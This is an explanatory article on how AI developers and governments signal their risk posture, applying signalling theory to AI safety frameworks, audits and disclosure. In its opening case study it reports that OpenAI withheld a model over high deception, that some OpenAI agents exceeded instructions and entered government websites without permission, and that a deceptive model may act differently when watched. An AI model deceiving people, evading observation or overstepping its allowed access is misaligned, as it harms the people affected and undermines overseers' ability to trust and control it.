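# Risk posture and risk signalling by AI developers and governments

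## What risk posture and risk signals are

An organisation's risk posture is how much risk it accepts and what it does to stay within that limit. For an AI developer, this includes how dangerous a model may be before the company withholds it, how long staff test it, and who has the authority to stop a release. For a government, it includes how much risk it lets companies impose on the public and how it uses AI in its own agencies and armed forces. Outsiders cannot see a posture directly, so they infer it from risk signals, which are statements or acts that bear on it, such as a press release, a published policy or a cancelled product. The organisation, which knows its own posture, is the sender, and the outsiders who must infer it are the receivers.

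Economists and biologists studied this kind of inference long before anyone applied it to AI. *Signaling Games* (2007), a survey of the formal theory, applies the term "signalling game" to any strategic setting in which players infer hidden information from their opponents' actions. One of its examples is the diploma on a doctor's wall. Patients cannot test the doctor's skill, so they infer it from the diploma, knowing that diplomas are indirect evidence and that people sometimes manipulate them.

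### One delay and its readers

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. A week earlier the company had paused training of its most advanced models. By then it had disclosed that some of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Jain also described what the company considered high levels of deception in the new model.

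Reports differed even on the basic fact of what OpenAI had done. Beaumont wrote of a delay, Ray of a model that OpenAI would not release, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, of a cancelled launch. The difference matters because a delay costs a company some weeks of sales, while a cancellation may write off much of the work. The Wall Street Journal had also broken the story before OpenAI confirmed it, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the next day.

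A rival developer would probably ask what the decision implies about OpenAI's lead. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and two further models the week before, and Gangwar describes expectations that GPT-6.1 would be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human assistance. The rival can conclude that a stronger system exists and that OpenAI cannot yet control it well enough to sell it. It could respond by hurrying a competing model to market or by taking more time over safety. The AI policy researcher Brundage points out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that competitors want to know that others are taking precautions, because they then have less need to cut corners to keep up. That month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon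 Musk of xAI later backed him, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

For a regulator, the procedure matters more than the lead. It is somewhat reassuring that somebody inside OpenAI tested for unauthorised behaviour, found it, and could get a release stopped. But OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, and a regulator who hears that a model fell short still doesn't know what the standard was. Because the news came on the eve of a White House meeting, a suspicious official might wonder whether the company hoped to show that it needed no new rules. Another official might conclude that behaviour like this, in a company's most advanced line of models, is a reason to regulate.

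Investors see postponed revenue. Altman had already said on 12 September that OpenAI was delaying its initial public offering amid safety concerns (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). Two days later, shares in SoftBank, a large backer of OpenAI, fell by as much as 13% while AI stocks in general dropped on calls for a slowdown. The fall came two weeks before the GPT-6.1 decision, so it is evidence of how shareholders reacted to talk of slowing down, not to the decision itself. Lenders seem to have been calmer. SoftBank secured an $11.87 billion loan for OpenAI against a target of $10 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*). An investor with a long horizon might even welcome the delay, since a model that deceives its users exposes its developer to lawsuits.

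A foreign government has the hardest task, because it must also judge what the American state might do with a model that the public cannot buy. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many purposes) make this difficult. A civilian model is easy to repurpose for military use, so other states can infer little about a state's intentions from the model's existence. An episode earlier in September shows how poorly a call for caution can be received abroad. Amodei's essay in favour of a slowdown also urged Washington not to sell advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the warning as fearmongering days before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to The News International's *China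 hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Because the essay combined the two requests, the one for chip controls gave Chinese officials an obvious reason to discount the part about safety.

A government that evacuates civilians as a precaution may appear to be preparing for war (commentary in The Japan Times, 2023), and one that holds back its weapons may appear to be abandoning an ally.

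Other audiences for a developer's signals include its customers, the general public and its own employees, who have to decide whether to stay. A public announcement reaches all of these audiences at once, so a company that wants to look careful to a regulator and fast to its shareholders has to do both with the same words, and each audience may also notice the part meant for the other.

### Intentions, capabilities and governance capacity

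Much of the disagreement between these readers arises because they are asking about different hidden facts. Some ask what the sender intends, for example whether OpenAI would give up income for safety. Others ask what the sender's systems can do. Still others ask about its governance capacity, which is whether it has the people, knowledge, legal powers and procedures to carry out its own decisions about risk.

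The same news can push a receiver's estimates of these facts in opposite directions. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 is some evidence of good intentions, but it is also evidence that the company has trained a system that deceives people and oversteps its instructions. The evidence on governance capacity is mixed, because the company found the problem in testing before release, but its controls had earlier failed to keep other agents out of government websites.

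A company can have good intentions or governance capacity without having the other. It may sincerely plan to stop at a dangerous point but have no test that would detect that point. Another company may have excellent tests but an executive who overrules them. Expertise would help the first company but do very little for the second, which needs somebody able to constrain it. Governments have the same difficulty. Brundage gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in the US Department of Commerce that should be tracking illicit use of AI chips overseas. Its budget is very small, and journalists have done some of this work instead. The United States may be entirely serious about its chip rules, but a foreign observer who wants to know what it can enforce would do well to look at the agency's staff and budget.

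Intentions are the hardest of these facts to determine. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) considers two developers who state the same ethical commitments, one honestly and the other to please customers and regulators, and concludes that no observer can detect the difference in intention itself. Even if the employees who draft a company's ethical principles are sincere, the document may predict nothing about the company's conduct if its incentives conflict with those principles. Competence is easier to judge because past performance provides evidence of it. Rosenstock therefore borrows an account of trustworthiness from the philosopher Karen Jones, in which a trustworthy party is competent in the relevant domain and treats the fact that someone is counting on it as a compelling reason to act accordingly.

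In simple signalling models, the sender knows the truth. In the most basic version, which Rosenstock sets out, the sender sees whether a coin has landed heads or tails and the receiver has to rely on the sender's message. A developer is less certain of a new AI model's capabilities, because its tests cover only a sample of the situations the model will meet, and a model inclined to deceive may behave differently when it is being watched. The developer's assurance can therefore be honest but wrong, so a receiver has to judge both whether the developer is telling the truth and whether it is in a position to know it.

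Any answer can also go out of date. Brundage asks that outsiders have high confidence both that a developer has no current plan to cause harm and that visible signs would appear early enough for others to act if this changed. This is a demanding condition because a company can replace its chief executive or run short of money within months, and evidence of what it intended last year may then be of little use.

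### Signals and indices

The best way to sort this evidence is the distinction between signals and indices that the political scientist Robert Jervis drew in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Jervis was studying how states judge one another's resolve. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* explains that the book combined the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on how people present themselves in everyday life with Thomas Schelling's work on threats and bargaining. A signal is something an actor sends to influence what others believe, and a dishonest actor can usually send it as easily as an honest one. An index is evidence that others believe because the actor would find it very hard to manipulate, either because faking it would require too great a sacrifice or because it is too closely tied to what the actor is.

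Snyder equates Jervis's signals and indices with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals, respectively. The match is loose, because a sender chooses to send a costly signal but may want to hide an index. The term "risk signal" covers both Jervis's signals and his indices, since people infer a posture from both.

Jain's assurance that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for safety is a signal in Jervis's sense. It may well be true, but a careless company would have the same reason to give it, so a receiver should change their beliefs very little based on the words alone.

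The agents' unauthorised visits to government websites are closer to an index, because they depended on how the models behaved and how well the company's controls held, and publicity could not have strengthened those controls at the time. The disclosure of the visits, however, is a signal, because OpenAI chose when and how to make it. The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how hard it looks for them, so a developer with nothing to report may be safe or may not be looking. Records kept by others, such as a website's own access logs, do not depend on how hard the developer looks.

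OpenAI's stated reason for delaying GPT-6.1 is a signal, while the model's absence from the market is closer to an index because any customer can check it. That absence doesn't confirm the stated reason, however, since companies also hold back products that are unfinished or too expensive to run.

An index also does not stay reliable for ever. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and illustrates it with the story of a British colonial bounty on dead cobras that encouraged people to breed them. A model's score on a fairness or safety test is informative while developers have little reason to aim for a high one. Once customers and regulators reward high scores, developers will find ways to raise them without making the model fairer or safer. Rosenstock also places signals on a scale of how easy they are to fake, using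 examples from biology. A gazelle cannot fake the high leap that shows a predator its agility, but some harmless frogs have the same bright colours as poisonous ones.

### The main safety documents

The companies that appear most often in this subject are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Before a release, they know things about their models that outsiders cannot know, and most of what they publish about safety is an attempt to convey some of this knowledge.

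A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing models for severe risks and on what it will do at stated danger thresholds. A company might promise, for example, to add particular safeguards or hold a model back if tests show that the model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework.

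A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. It is mostly evidence of what the model can do, whereas a framework is mostly evidence of what the developer intends. The developer writes the card and can mislead readers by omission even if every statement is accurate, because readers tend to assume that a report gives them about as much information as they need. Rosenstock notes that technology companies commonly stress a good result on one measure and leave out poor results on related ones, and that people regard this as ordinary business.

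In an outside audit, people who do not work for the developer examine its models, records or procedures and report what they find. An audit can assess governance capacity, which a company's own publications reveal little about. It can also protect trade secrets, because a neutral auditor can attest that a claim is true without passing on all the evidence. Brundage recommends this arrangement. Auditors still depend on what the company lets them see, and Brundage wants whistleblowers to report abuses such as a laboratory deceptively choosing which model to show its auditors.

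### Names for the subject

Researchers have not agreed on a name for risk posture and risk signals, and their terms differ in scope. In 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the term "costly signals", from international relations, to AI. The term refers to statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down or fails to deliver. CSET applies the idea to military AI, to governments that promote "democratic AI" and to companies that release language models. It warns that companies may think about these harms differently from governments, and accepts that some signals are unintentional.

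Other writers use the term "credible commitments" for promises that others expect the sender to keep, because keeping them will be in the sender's interest or breaking them will be impossible. Rosenstock finds this concept too narrow because it focuses on promises. Many people who want to judge a developer have no power to extract a promise, and AI work is often too complex for them to tell whether the developer has kept one. Rosenstock's own term, "beneficence signaling", covers any way developers can express that their technology and the process behind it are conducive to socially beneficial outcomes. This includes what a company visibly does, what it leaves unsaid, and the by-products of ordinary business that nobody meant as a message.

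Brundage prefers the phrase credibly signalling "benignness", which means showing that an AI system or an organisation is not a significant danger to third parties. Brundage considered "safety" too narrow because people in the field often use it only for accidents, not deliberate misuse, and thought "verifiable" sometimes set too high a bar. Benignness excludes economic harm, such as job losses. It is also a weaker standard than beneficence, since a technology can be harmless to bystanders without being very useful to anyone.

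Both of these last terms apply to senders who want to look safe, but senders who don't want to look safe also send risk signals. Brundage allows that a military may see value in making its AI appear more threatening to deter an enemy, and a start-up courting investors may want them to know that caution won't slow it down.

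## When a message can be believed: cheap talk, costly signals and proof

A developer can usually announce that its new model is safe at no cost. If nobody can check the claim and it doesn't commit the developer to anything, economists call it cheap talk. Cheap talk can still be informative. Dean's Columbia University lecture slides, *Cheap Talk* (2017), give the example of a bomb disposal squad, whose members can rely on what they tell one another because they all want the same outcome. Words become less reliable when the sender would gain if the receiver believed something slightly false. The further their interests diverge, the less the receiver can learn from words alone, and beyond a certain point the sender needs a costly signal or evidence that others can check.

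### How diverging interests blur a message

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel built the standard model of cheap talk. A sender who knows the value of some number sends a message about it to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In the model, the sender in effect reports only which interval the number lies in.

*Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out the simplest version, in which a number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In an AI setting, the number could stand for how safe a new model is, with 1 the safest. The receiver could be a regulator who decides, on the same scale, how much freedom to give the developer. The regulator wants the freedom to match the safety exactly, while the developer always wants a little more, by an amount b called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between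 the regulator's decision and the decision that side prefers.

Suppose b is 0.05 and the regulator believes any number it is given. A developer whose model has a safety of 0.40 will report 0.45 and get exactly what it wants. Once the regulator learns to subtract 0.05, the developer will add 0.10, and so on, so no exact code can last. A coarse code, with only broad categories, can last because the developer can no longer exaggerate by a small amount. It has to move up a whole category, which may give it more freedom than it wants.

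With a bias of 0.05, the code can have three categories, with cut-offs near 0.133 and 0.467. The regulator answers each message with the middle of its interval, which is about 0.07 for "low", 0.30 for "medium" and 0.73 for "high". A developer exactly at the first cut-off would like a decision of 0.183. "Low" leads to a decision 0.117 below that and "medium" to one 0.117 above it, so the developer is indifferent between them. Developers with less safe models prefer to say "low", those with somewhat safer models prefer to say "medium", and none has a reason to lie. Wolitzky uses this indifference to derive the general rule that each cut-off equals twice the one before it, minus the one before that, plus four times the bias.

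The rule makes each interval wider than the one below it by 4b, here 0.2, so only a limited number can fit. Dean shows that p messages are possible when 1/p + 2b(1 − p) is greater than zero. (Dean gives the bias the opposite sign, which reverses the order of the intervals but doesn't change their number.) A bias of 0.05 allows three messages but not four. A bias of 0.01 allows seven, and a bias of 0.1 only two. At 0.25 or above, every developer sends the same message, so the regulator learns nothing from it.

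Because of this widening, the reassuring message is also the vaguest. "High" covers more than half of all cases, including models at 0.47 and at 0.99, while "low" covers only the bottom 13%. A regulator can therefore take a developer's bad news quite literally but should treat good news as covering a broad range, however precise the wording.

The blurring hurts the developer too. Wolitzky shows that in this version of the model, both sides prefer the code that conveys more information. Three messages cut the regulator's average squared error by about four fifths compared with no communication, so cheap talk is valuable when the parties have nearly the same interests.

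Even in these models, there is always an outcome, which economists call babbling, in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender, knowing this, might as well say anything. If the sender wants the same answer whatever the truth is, as a developer does when it only wants permission to release an AI model, its words on a yes-or-no question carry no information.

Even a sender like that can sometimes make an informative comparison. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants only to make a sale, and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller gains nothing by naming the worse good, so the buyer can believe a statement about which is better, and in the example the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds. By the same reasoning, a regulator could learn something from a developer that names the safer of two models, although it would learn nothing from hearing that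 both are safe. The result is fragile because it depends on the seller having no preference between the goods, and a developer that earns more from one model would prefer that model.

Cheap talk also helps people coordinate. In one of Dean's examples, each villager has to decide whether to join a hunt at a private cost. Everyone gains 1 if the whole village hunts and nothing otherwise, and some villagers may have costs above 1. Without communication, nobody hunts. If each villager first says yes or no, those with costs below 1 say yes, and they all hunt if nobody has said no. Companies that would each slow AI development if all the others did are in a similar position, and public statements like those that followed Amodei's call in September 2026 might help them find out whether the others would. However, a developer might gain a great deal if its rivals slowed down while it carried on, whereas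 a villager who stays at home gains nothing from a false yes, so the developer's yes is less credible.

A regulator could also ask two developers about the same risk. Wolitzky shows that both will report honestly if the regulator answers any disagreement between their reports with a response that both would hate. Wolitzky doubts that such a response is always available. Two companies that share an interest in light regulation might also agree to give the same false report.

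### Why the cost has to differ

A sender's type is the hidden trait that a receiver wants to learn about, such as whether a developer is careful or careless. Every developer wants to be thought careful, so the statement "we are careful" has the same problem as a request for permission. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when a costly action can succeed where such a statement fails. Spence took the terms "signal" and "index" from Jervis and applied them to job applicants, whose education is a signal because they can change it.

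In Spence's numerical example, an employer cannot tell workers who are worth 1 from workers who are worth 2. Any worker can acquire education, but an amount y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to workers who reach a required level of education and 1 to everybody else. If that level is between 1 and 2, reaching it costs the less productive workers more than the extra pay and the more productive workers less, so only the more productive workers reach it. The employer is then right to believe that workers who reach the level are worth 2 and the others are worth 1, even though the education teaches nothing of use to the employer. Spence calls the difference in costs a "critical assumption", because without it everyone would acquire the same amount of education and the employer could infer nothing from it.

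The same logic applies to a developer that invites an outside audit. Suppose that a reputation for care is worth 10 to any developer. The audit costs a careful developer 4, mostly in staff time, and a careless one 14, because it must first put its records in order and fix the faults that auditors would otherwise report. The careful developer gains 6 by accepting, while the careless one would lose 4 and so refuses. Anyone can then tell the two apart by watching who accepts, which economists call a separating outcome.

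If the audit costs both of them 4, the careless developer can also expect a net gain of 6 from the reputation. Both accept, so the receiver learns nothing, which is called a pooling outcome. Acceptance then earns only the average reputation of all developers, so they will keep paying for audits only while that average is worth more than 4. Charging both of them 14 doesn't help, because then neither accepts. The audit can show which developers are careful only if its price differs between careful and careless developers.

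The example assumes that a reputation for care is worth the same to everyone. If a careless developer has more to hide from the regulator, the reputation may be worth 20 to it, and it will then pay the 14 as well. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that sunk costs can fail as signals between states in the same way, because an aggressive state may gain more than a restrained one from looking restrained.

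The cost of a signal may also differ for reasons unrelated to what the receiver wants to know. Spence notes that education can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because it may be easier for people with one ability but no easier for people with another. A large company with a compliance department might pay 4 for an audit however careless it is, and a start-up might pay 14 however careful. Accepting the audit would then reveal a company's size rather than how careful it is. Before drawing conclusions from an expensive act, a receiver has to consider who would find it cheaper. Among AI companies, that is often the one with the most money.

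Any requirement between 1 and 2 works in Spence's example, and nothing in the market pushes it down to the cheapest level that would do. What counts as enough depends on what the audience has come to expect. Signalling can also leave the honest worse off. If three quarters of developers are careful and no audits exist, every developer enjoys an average reputation worth 7.5, which is more than the 6 that a careful one keeps after paying for an audit. Once audits exist, however, a developer that refuses looks careless, so the careful ones pay. A careful company might therefore oppose an audit scheme for financial reasons, and its opposition is weak evidence that it has something to hide. (Audits may of course be worth having anyway, since auditors can find dangerous faults.)

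AI development differs from Spence's labour market in two ways. Employers in his model eventually see how productive their workers are, and they correct their beliefs with each new group of applicants. Severe AI accidents are rare, so a careless developer can go for years without an event that would expose it, and mistaken beliefs about which signals indicate care may last as long. Spence's applicants also appear too seldom to build a reputation for honest signalling, whereas the few frontier developers return to the same regulators and customers with every release. The prospect of losing credibility can therefore deter some of the dishonest signalling that costs deter in Spence's model.

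### Promises with a penalty

Instead of paying in advance, a developer can tie its hands, which means making a promise that will harm it only if it breaks the promise. A company might publicly promise to complete certain tests before every release and accept a fine, a lost contract or a public scandal if it skips them.

Careful developers sometimes break promises too, because of mistakes, emergencies or tests that turn out to be unworkable. Suppose they break this one 10% of the time, careless developers break it 80% of the time, and a reputation for care is still worth 10. With a penalty of F, a careful developer expects to lose 0.1F and a careless one 0.8F. The careless developer won't make the promise if 0.8F is more than 10, which means a penalty above 12.5. The careful one will make it if 0.1F is less than 10, which means a penalty below 100. Any penalty between 12.5 and 100 therefore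 separates them. Above 100, even careful developers won't make the promise, so a harsher penalty doesn't always make the signal more informative.

These figures assume that outsiders detect every breach. If they detect only a quarter, the expected losses fall to 0.025F and 0.2F, and the range becomes 50 to 400. Weak monitoring therefore requires heavier penalties, which some companies cannot pay. A start-up with assets of only 40, for example, could not separate itself in this way at that detection rate, because the minimum penalty is 50.

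Uneven detection does more damage. Suppose a careful developer keeps good records and reports its own failures, so 80% of its breaches come to light, while outsiders discover only 10% of a careless developer's. If the careful developer commits a breach 10% of the time and the careless one 80% of the time, each faces the penalty 8% of the time, and no penalty of any size can separate them. A regulator that punishes every reported breach equally, without looking for unreported ones, may be creating this situation.

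If detection is good, an honest sender loses less by tying its hands than by paying in advance. With a penalty of 20, the careful developer expects to lose 2, compared with 4 for the audit, and the careless developer still expects to lose 16. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, reached a similar result in a model of international crises. Leaders can tie their hands by making threats that their own public will punish them for abandoning, or they can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops. On average they do better by tying their hands, although this also raises the risk of war. A developer takes a comparable risk if it promises to halt at a danger threshold that later proves badly chosen, because it must then either halt for no good reason or accept the penalty for breaking its word.

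In Fearon's model nobody bluffs with either kind of signal. Fearon recognized that real leaders sometimes do, and listed the reason as a puzzle. For AI companies, the wording of their promises may partly explain it. If a promise is so vague that nobody can tell whether the company has broken it, the chance of detection is close to zero and the promise is cheap talk.

### Four kinds of cost

Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the cost falls and in whether it depends on what the sender does later. A sunk cost falls immediately, whatever the sender does later, while the cost of tied hands falls later and only if the sender breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, treated these two differences separately, which gives four kinds of cost. Quek added installment costs, which the sender will incur in future whatever it does, and reducible costs, which the sender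 incurs at once but can recover, wholly or partly, by doing what it said it would do. CSET applied all four to AI in 2023, and the examples in the table are CSET's.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
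| Sunk | At once | No | Large investments in testbeds and other test facilities |
| Installment | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Sustained verification of AI systems, or accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible | At once | Yes, the sender can offset the cost by keeping its word | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

CSET's general definition of a costly signal, one whose sender loses something if it backs down, fits the first row better than the others. A government that builds a testing facility has spent the money whether or not it acts on the results. Licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms, another of CSET's examples of a sunk cost, may place most of the expense on companies rather than on the government that sends the signal.

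Most real signals mix several kinds of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base on an ally's territory, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance an installment cost. A government's AI testing centre is similar, because it needs staff and computing power every year after it opens. A developer that postpones a release gives up sales it cannot recover. According to the policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), models earn the most in the few months before competitors catch up, and every week of delay shortens that period. If the developer has publicly promised not to release the model until certain tests are complete, it has also tied its hands.

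Unlike sunk costs, installment costs have the weakness that the sender may stop incurring them. Quek therefore suggests that some of them need to be backed by a further promise with its own penalty. A company that announces five years of funding for safety research has paid nothing yet, and a receiver should discount the announcement because the money comes later and because a new chief executive may cut the budget.

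Reducible costs are the least familiar of the four. Quek's main examples concern threats of war. A government that builds bomb shelters spends money at once, but if war comes, the lives saved offset some of the expense. This makes its threat to fight more believable, even if the shelters do nothing for its army. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. Soviet intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received this report among others just before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. Both steps reduced what the United States stood to lose in a war without making an American victory more likely.

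A sender that wants to reassure others has to reverse this, so that it recovers the cost if it holds back. Patell and Guest suggest an escrow, in which a state hands over assets, gets them back if it keeps its promise and forfeits them if it does not. A developer could similarly put down a deposit. A deposit of 20 would cost the careful developer 2 on average and the careless one 16, as in the previous example. The advantage is that nobody has to collect a fine from a company that may by then be bankrupt or too powerful to punish. A neutral party still has to hold the deposit and decide whether the developer has kept its word. Patell and Guest call such schemes relatively unprecedented between states.

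Quek tested all four mechanisms in December 2017 in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Each participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over territory. The threat carried one of the four kinds of cost, at a level of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

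| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four mechanisms, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost. The average ratings were slightly lower, but the differences could be due to chance. One explanation, which goes back to Fearon, is that a half-hearted signal suggests the sender is unwilling to bear the cost of a full one. If people judge AI companies the same way, a company that makes a small donation to safety research may gain nothing by it. High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs raised the ratings, while the evidence for installment costs was weaker. Only reducible costs made a clear difference at both the low and high levels.

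In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of participants who read about a costless threat found it credible, although in simple models of conflict such cheap talk should carry little or no information.

These results may not apply to AI. The participants were members of the public judging a threat between imaginary countries, and the experimenter told them the exact cost, which a real receiver has to estimate. The wording also affected the answers. A threat with no cost was the same in all four experiments, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. It is therefore safer to compare ratings along the rows of the table than down its columns. The participants who read about reducible costs may also have responded partly to the explicit statement that X would get its money back by going to war.

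### Proof, and what silence reveals

So far the sender has been free to lie. Sometimes the sender instead has evidence that the receiver can check, such as a signed report from an outside laboratory, and can only choose whether to show it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory of direct communication into two traditions. One, following Crawford and Sobel, lets the sender say anything. The other, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in separate papers in 1981, assumes that senders can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A published safety report usually falls between the two, because its publisher could lie but would risk a lawsuit or a leak.

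If senders can withhold information but cannot lie, the public should be able to treat silence as bad news. Suppose that every developer has an independently verified safety score of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, that each score is equally common, and that every developer wants to look as safe as possible. If all stay silent, the public will assume the average, 50. Developers with 75 or 100 therefore publish to look safer. The average among the silent developers falls to 25, so those with 50 publish too. That lowers the average to 12.5, so those with 25 publish, leaving only those with 0 silent. The public then knows every score, even though no law required anyone to publish. Economists call this process unravelling.

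The result depends on receivers assuming the worst about anything a sender leaves out. Readers of system cards often do not, so a developer that ran twenty tests and published only the best five may still impress them.

Unravelling also stops early if disclosure is expensive. Suppose that publishing a verified score costs the equivalent of 15 points of benefit in auditors' fees and staff time. Developers with scores of 50 or more still publish. Those with 25 would gain only 12.5 points by distinguishing themselves from those with 0, so they don't publish, and the public can no longer tell mediocre developers from dangerous ones. If the cost rises to 30, developers with 50 don't publish either. Disclosure by AI developers can also expose trade secrets or personal data, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* lists tensions between transparency, privacy and security among the trade-offs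 of signalling.

A more serious obstacle is doubt about whether the evidence exists. Suppose that publishing is free again, but half of all developers have never had their model tested and cannot prove this. A silent developer may now be hiding a bad score or may have no score to show. Developers that scored 50 or more publish, and those that scored 0 or 25 stay silent along with the untested. The average safety of this silent group is about 39, so outsiders rate a model at 39 even when its developer knows it scored 0. They also rate the untested models at 39, although those are worth 50 on average. But a developer that suspects its model is dangerous has a good reason not to test it, since it will be rated the same as if it had tested the model and hidden the result, and it avoids the risk of a damaging document.

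AI incident reporting in the European Union shows how hard it can be to interpret silence. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it reported a separate breach in Australia. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason. An outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI was hiding something or had honestly concluded that the law did not apply. In the Australian case, it may also have reported the breach in confidence. A clearer definition of a serious incident would remove legal uncertainty as an explanation, so outsiders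 could infer more from silence.

The unravelling argument also assumes a single audience. A developer with excellent test results may still withhold them because the details that would reassure a regulator would also help attackers find the remaining weaknesses, or reveal to a rival how capable the model is. The developer can show the results to the regulator in confidence, but the public won't see them, and anyone who treats silence as bad news will judge the developer too harshly.

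## How signalling differs from negotiation

A signal changes what others believe and needs no reply, whereas the parties to a negotiation exchange offers until they settle on terms that bind both sides. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its rivals could draw their own conclusions and choose whether to act on them. If OpenAI and Anthropic had negotiated a joint delay, they would have had to agree on which models it covered, how long it would last and what would happen to a company that broke it. Neither company could later have changed those terms alone.

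A signal fails when nobody believes it, but a negotiation can fail even if each side believes everything the other says. For example, the company in the lead may want everyone to stop now, while the company behind it wants to catch up first. A developer can commit itself to penalties for its own misconduct, but imposing penalties on a rival takes an agreement or a law.

### Tacit bargaining and conditional offers

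Rivals sometimes limit what they do without signing anything. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called this tacit bargaining. Parties who cannot or will not talk openly watch each other's conduct and adjust their own until they settle on a limit. One of Schelling's examples is poison gas, which the armies in Europe in the Second World War did not use against each other on the battlefield. They could find this limit easily because "no gas" is simple enough for everyone to recognise without discussion. Allowing "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, which enemies can hardly settle without talking.

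AI developers who want to slow down together have no line as obvious as that. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, but a rival cannot easily tell whether the company is training its next one at 80% of its usual speed.

An offer such as "we will slow if you do" lies between a signal and a negotiation. A company can publish it without consulting anyone, but it invites a reply and states a condition for the company's cooperation. The sender remains free to race if its rival races. This makes the offer weak evidence that the sender is willing to slow, since a developer that expects its rival to race can make the offer expecting never to have to slow. Even if two developers both make the offer sincerely, they can go on racing while each waits for the other to slow first. To get further, they have to negotiate who moves first and what counts as slowing.

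### When a believed signal is enough

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to slow down or race, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives their payoffs first in an assurance game and then in a prisoner's dilemma. The two games differ only in what a developer gains by racing while its rival slows down.

| What the developers do | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
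| Both slow | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| One races and the other slows | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other |

In the assurance game, a developer that is sure its rival will slow should slow too, for a payoff of 4 rather than 3. If it is sure the rival will race, it should race, for a payoff of 2 rather than 0. Usually it is sure of neither. If the rival slows with probability p, slowing earns 4p on average and racing earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so slowing is the better choice only if p is above two thirds.

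A signal alone can therefore change the outcome. A developer that puts the chance of its rival slowing at 60% expects a payoff of 2.4 from slowing and 2.6 from racing, so it races. If something the rival says or does raises that estimate to 70%, the expected payoff is 2.8 from slowing and 2.7 from racing, so it slows. Neither has to sign an agreement, and once both have slowed, neither has a reason to change course.

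The threshold is harder to reach with more companies. Suppose a developer has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to slow, and a single racer leaves the others with nothing. The chance that all four slow is about 66%, just below the two-thirds threshold, so the developer races even though it is quite confident that each rival will slow.

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a more basic difficulty in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). A developer that plans to race earns 3 if its rival slows and 2 if its rival races. It therefore wants the rival to slow, and will say "we will slow" just as a sincere developer would. The rival learns nothing from the statement, so its estimate should stay at 60%.

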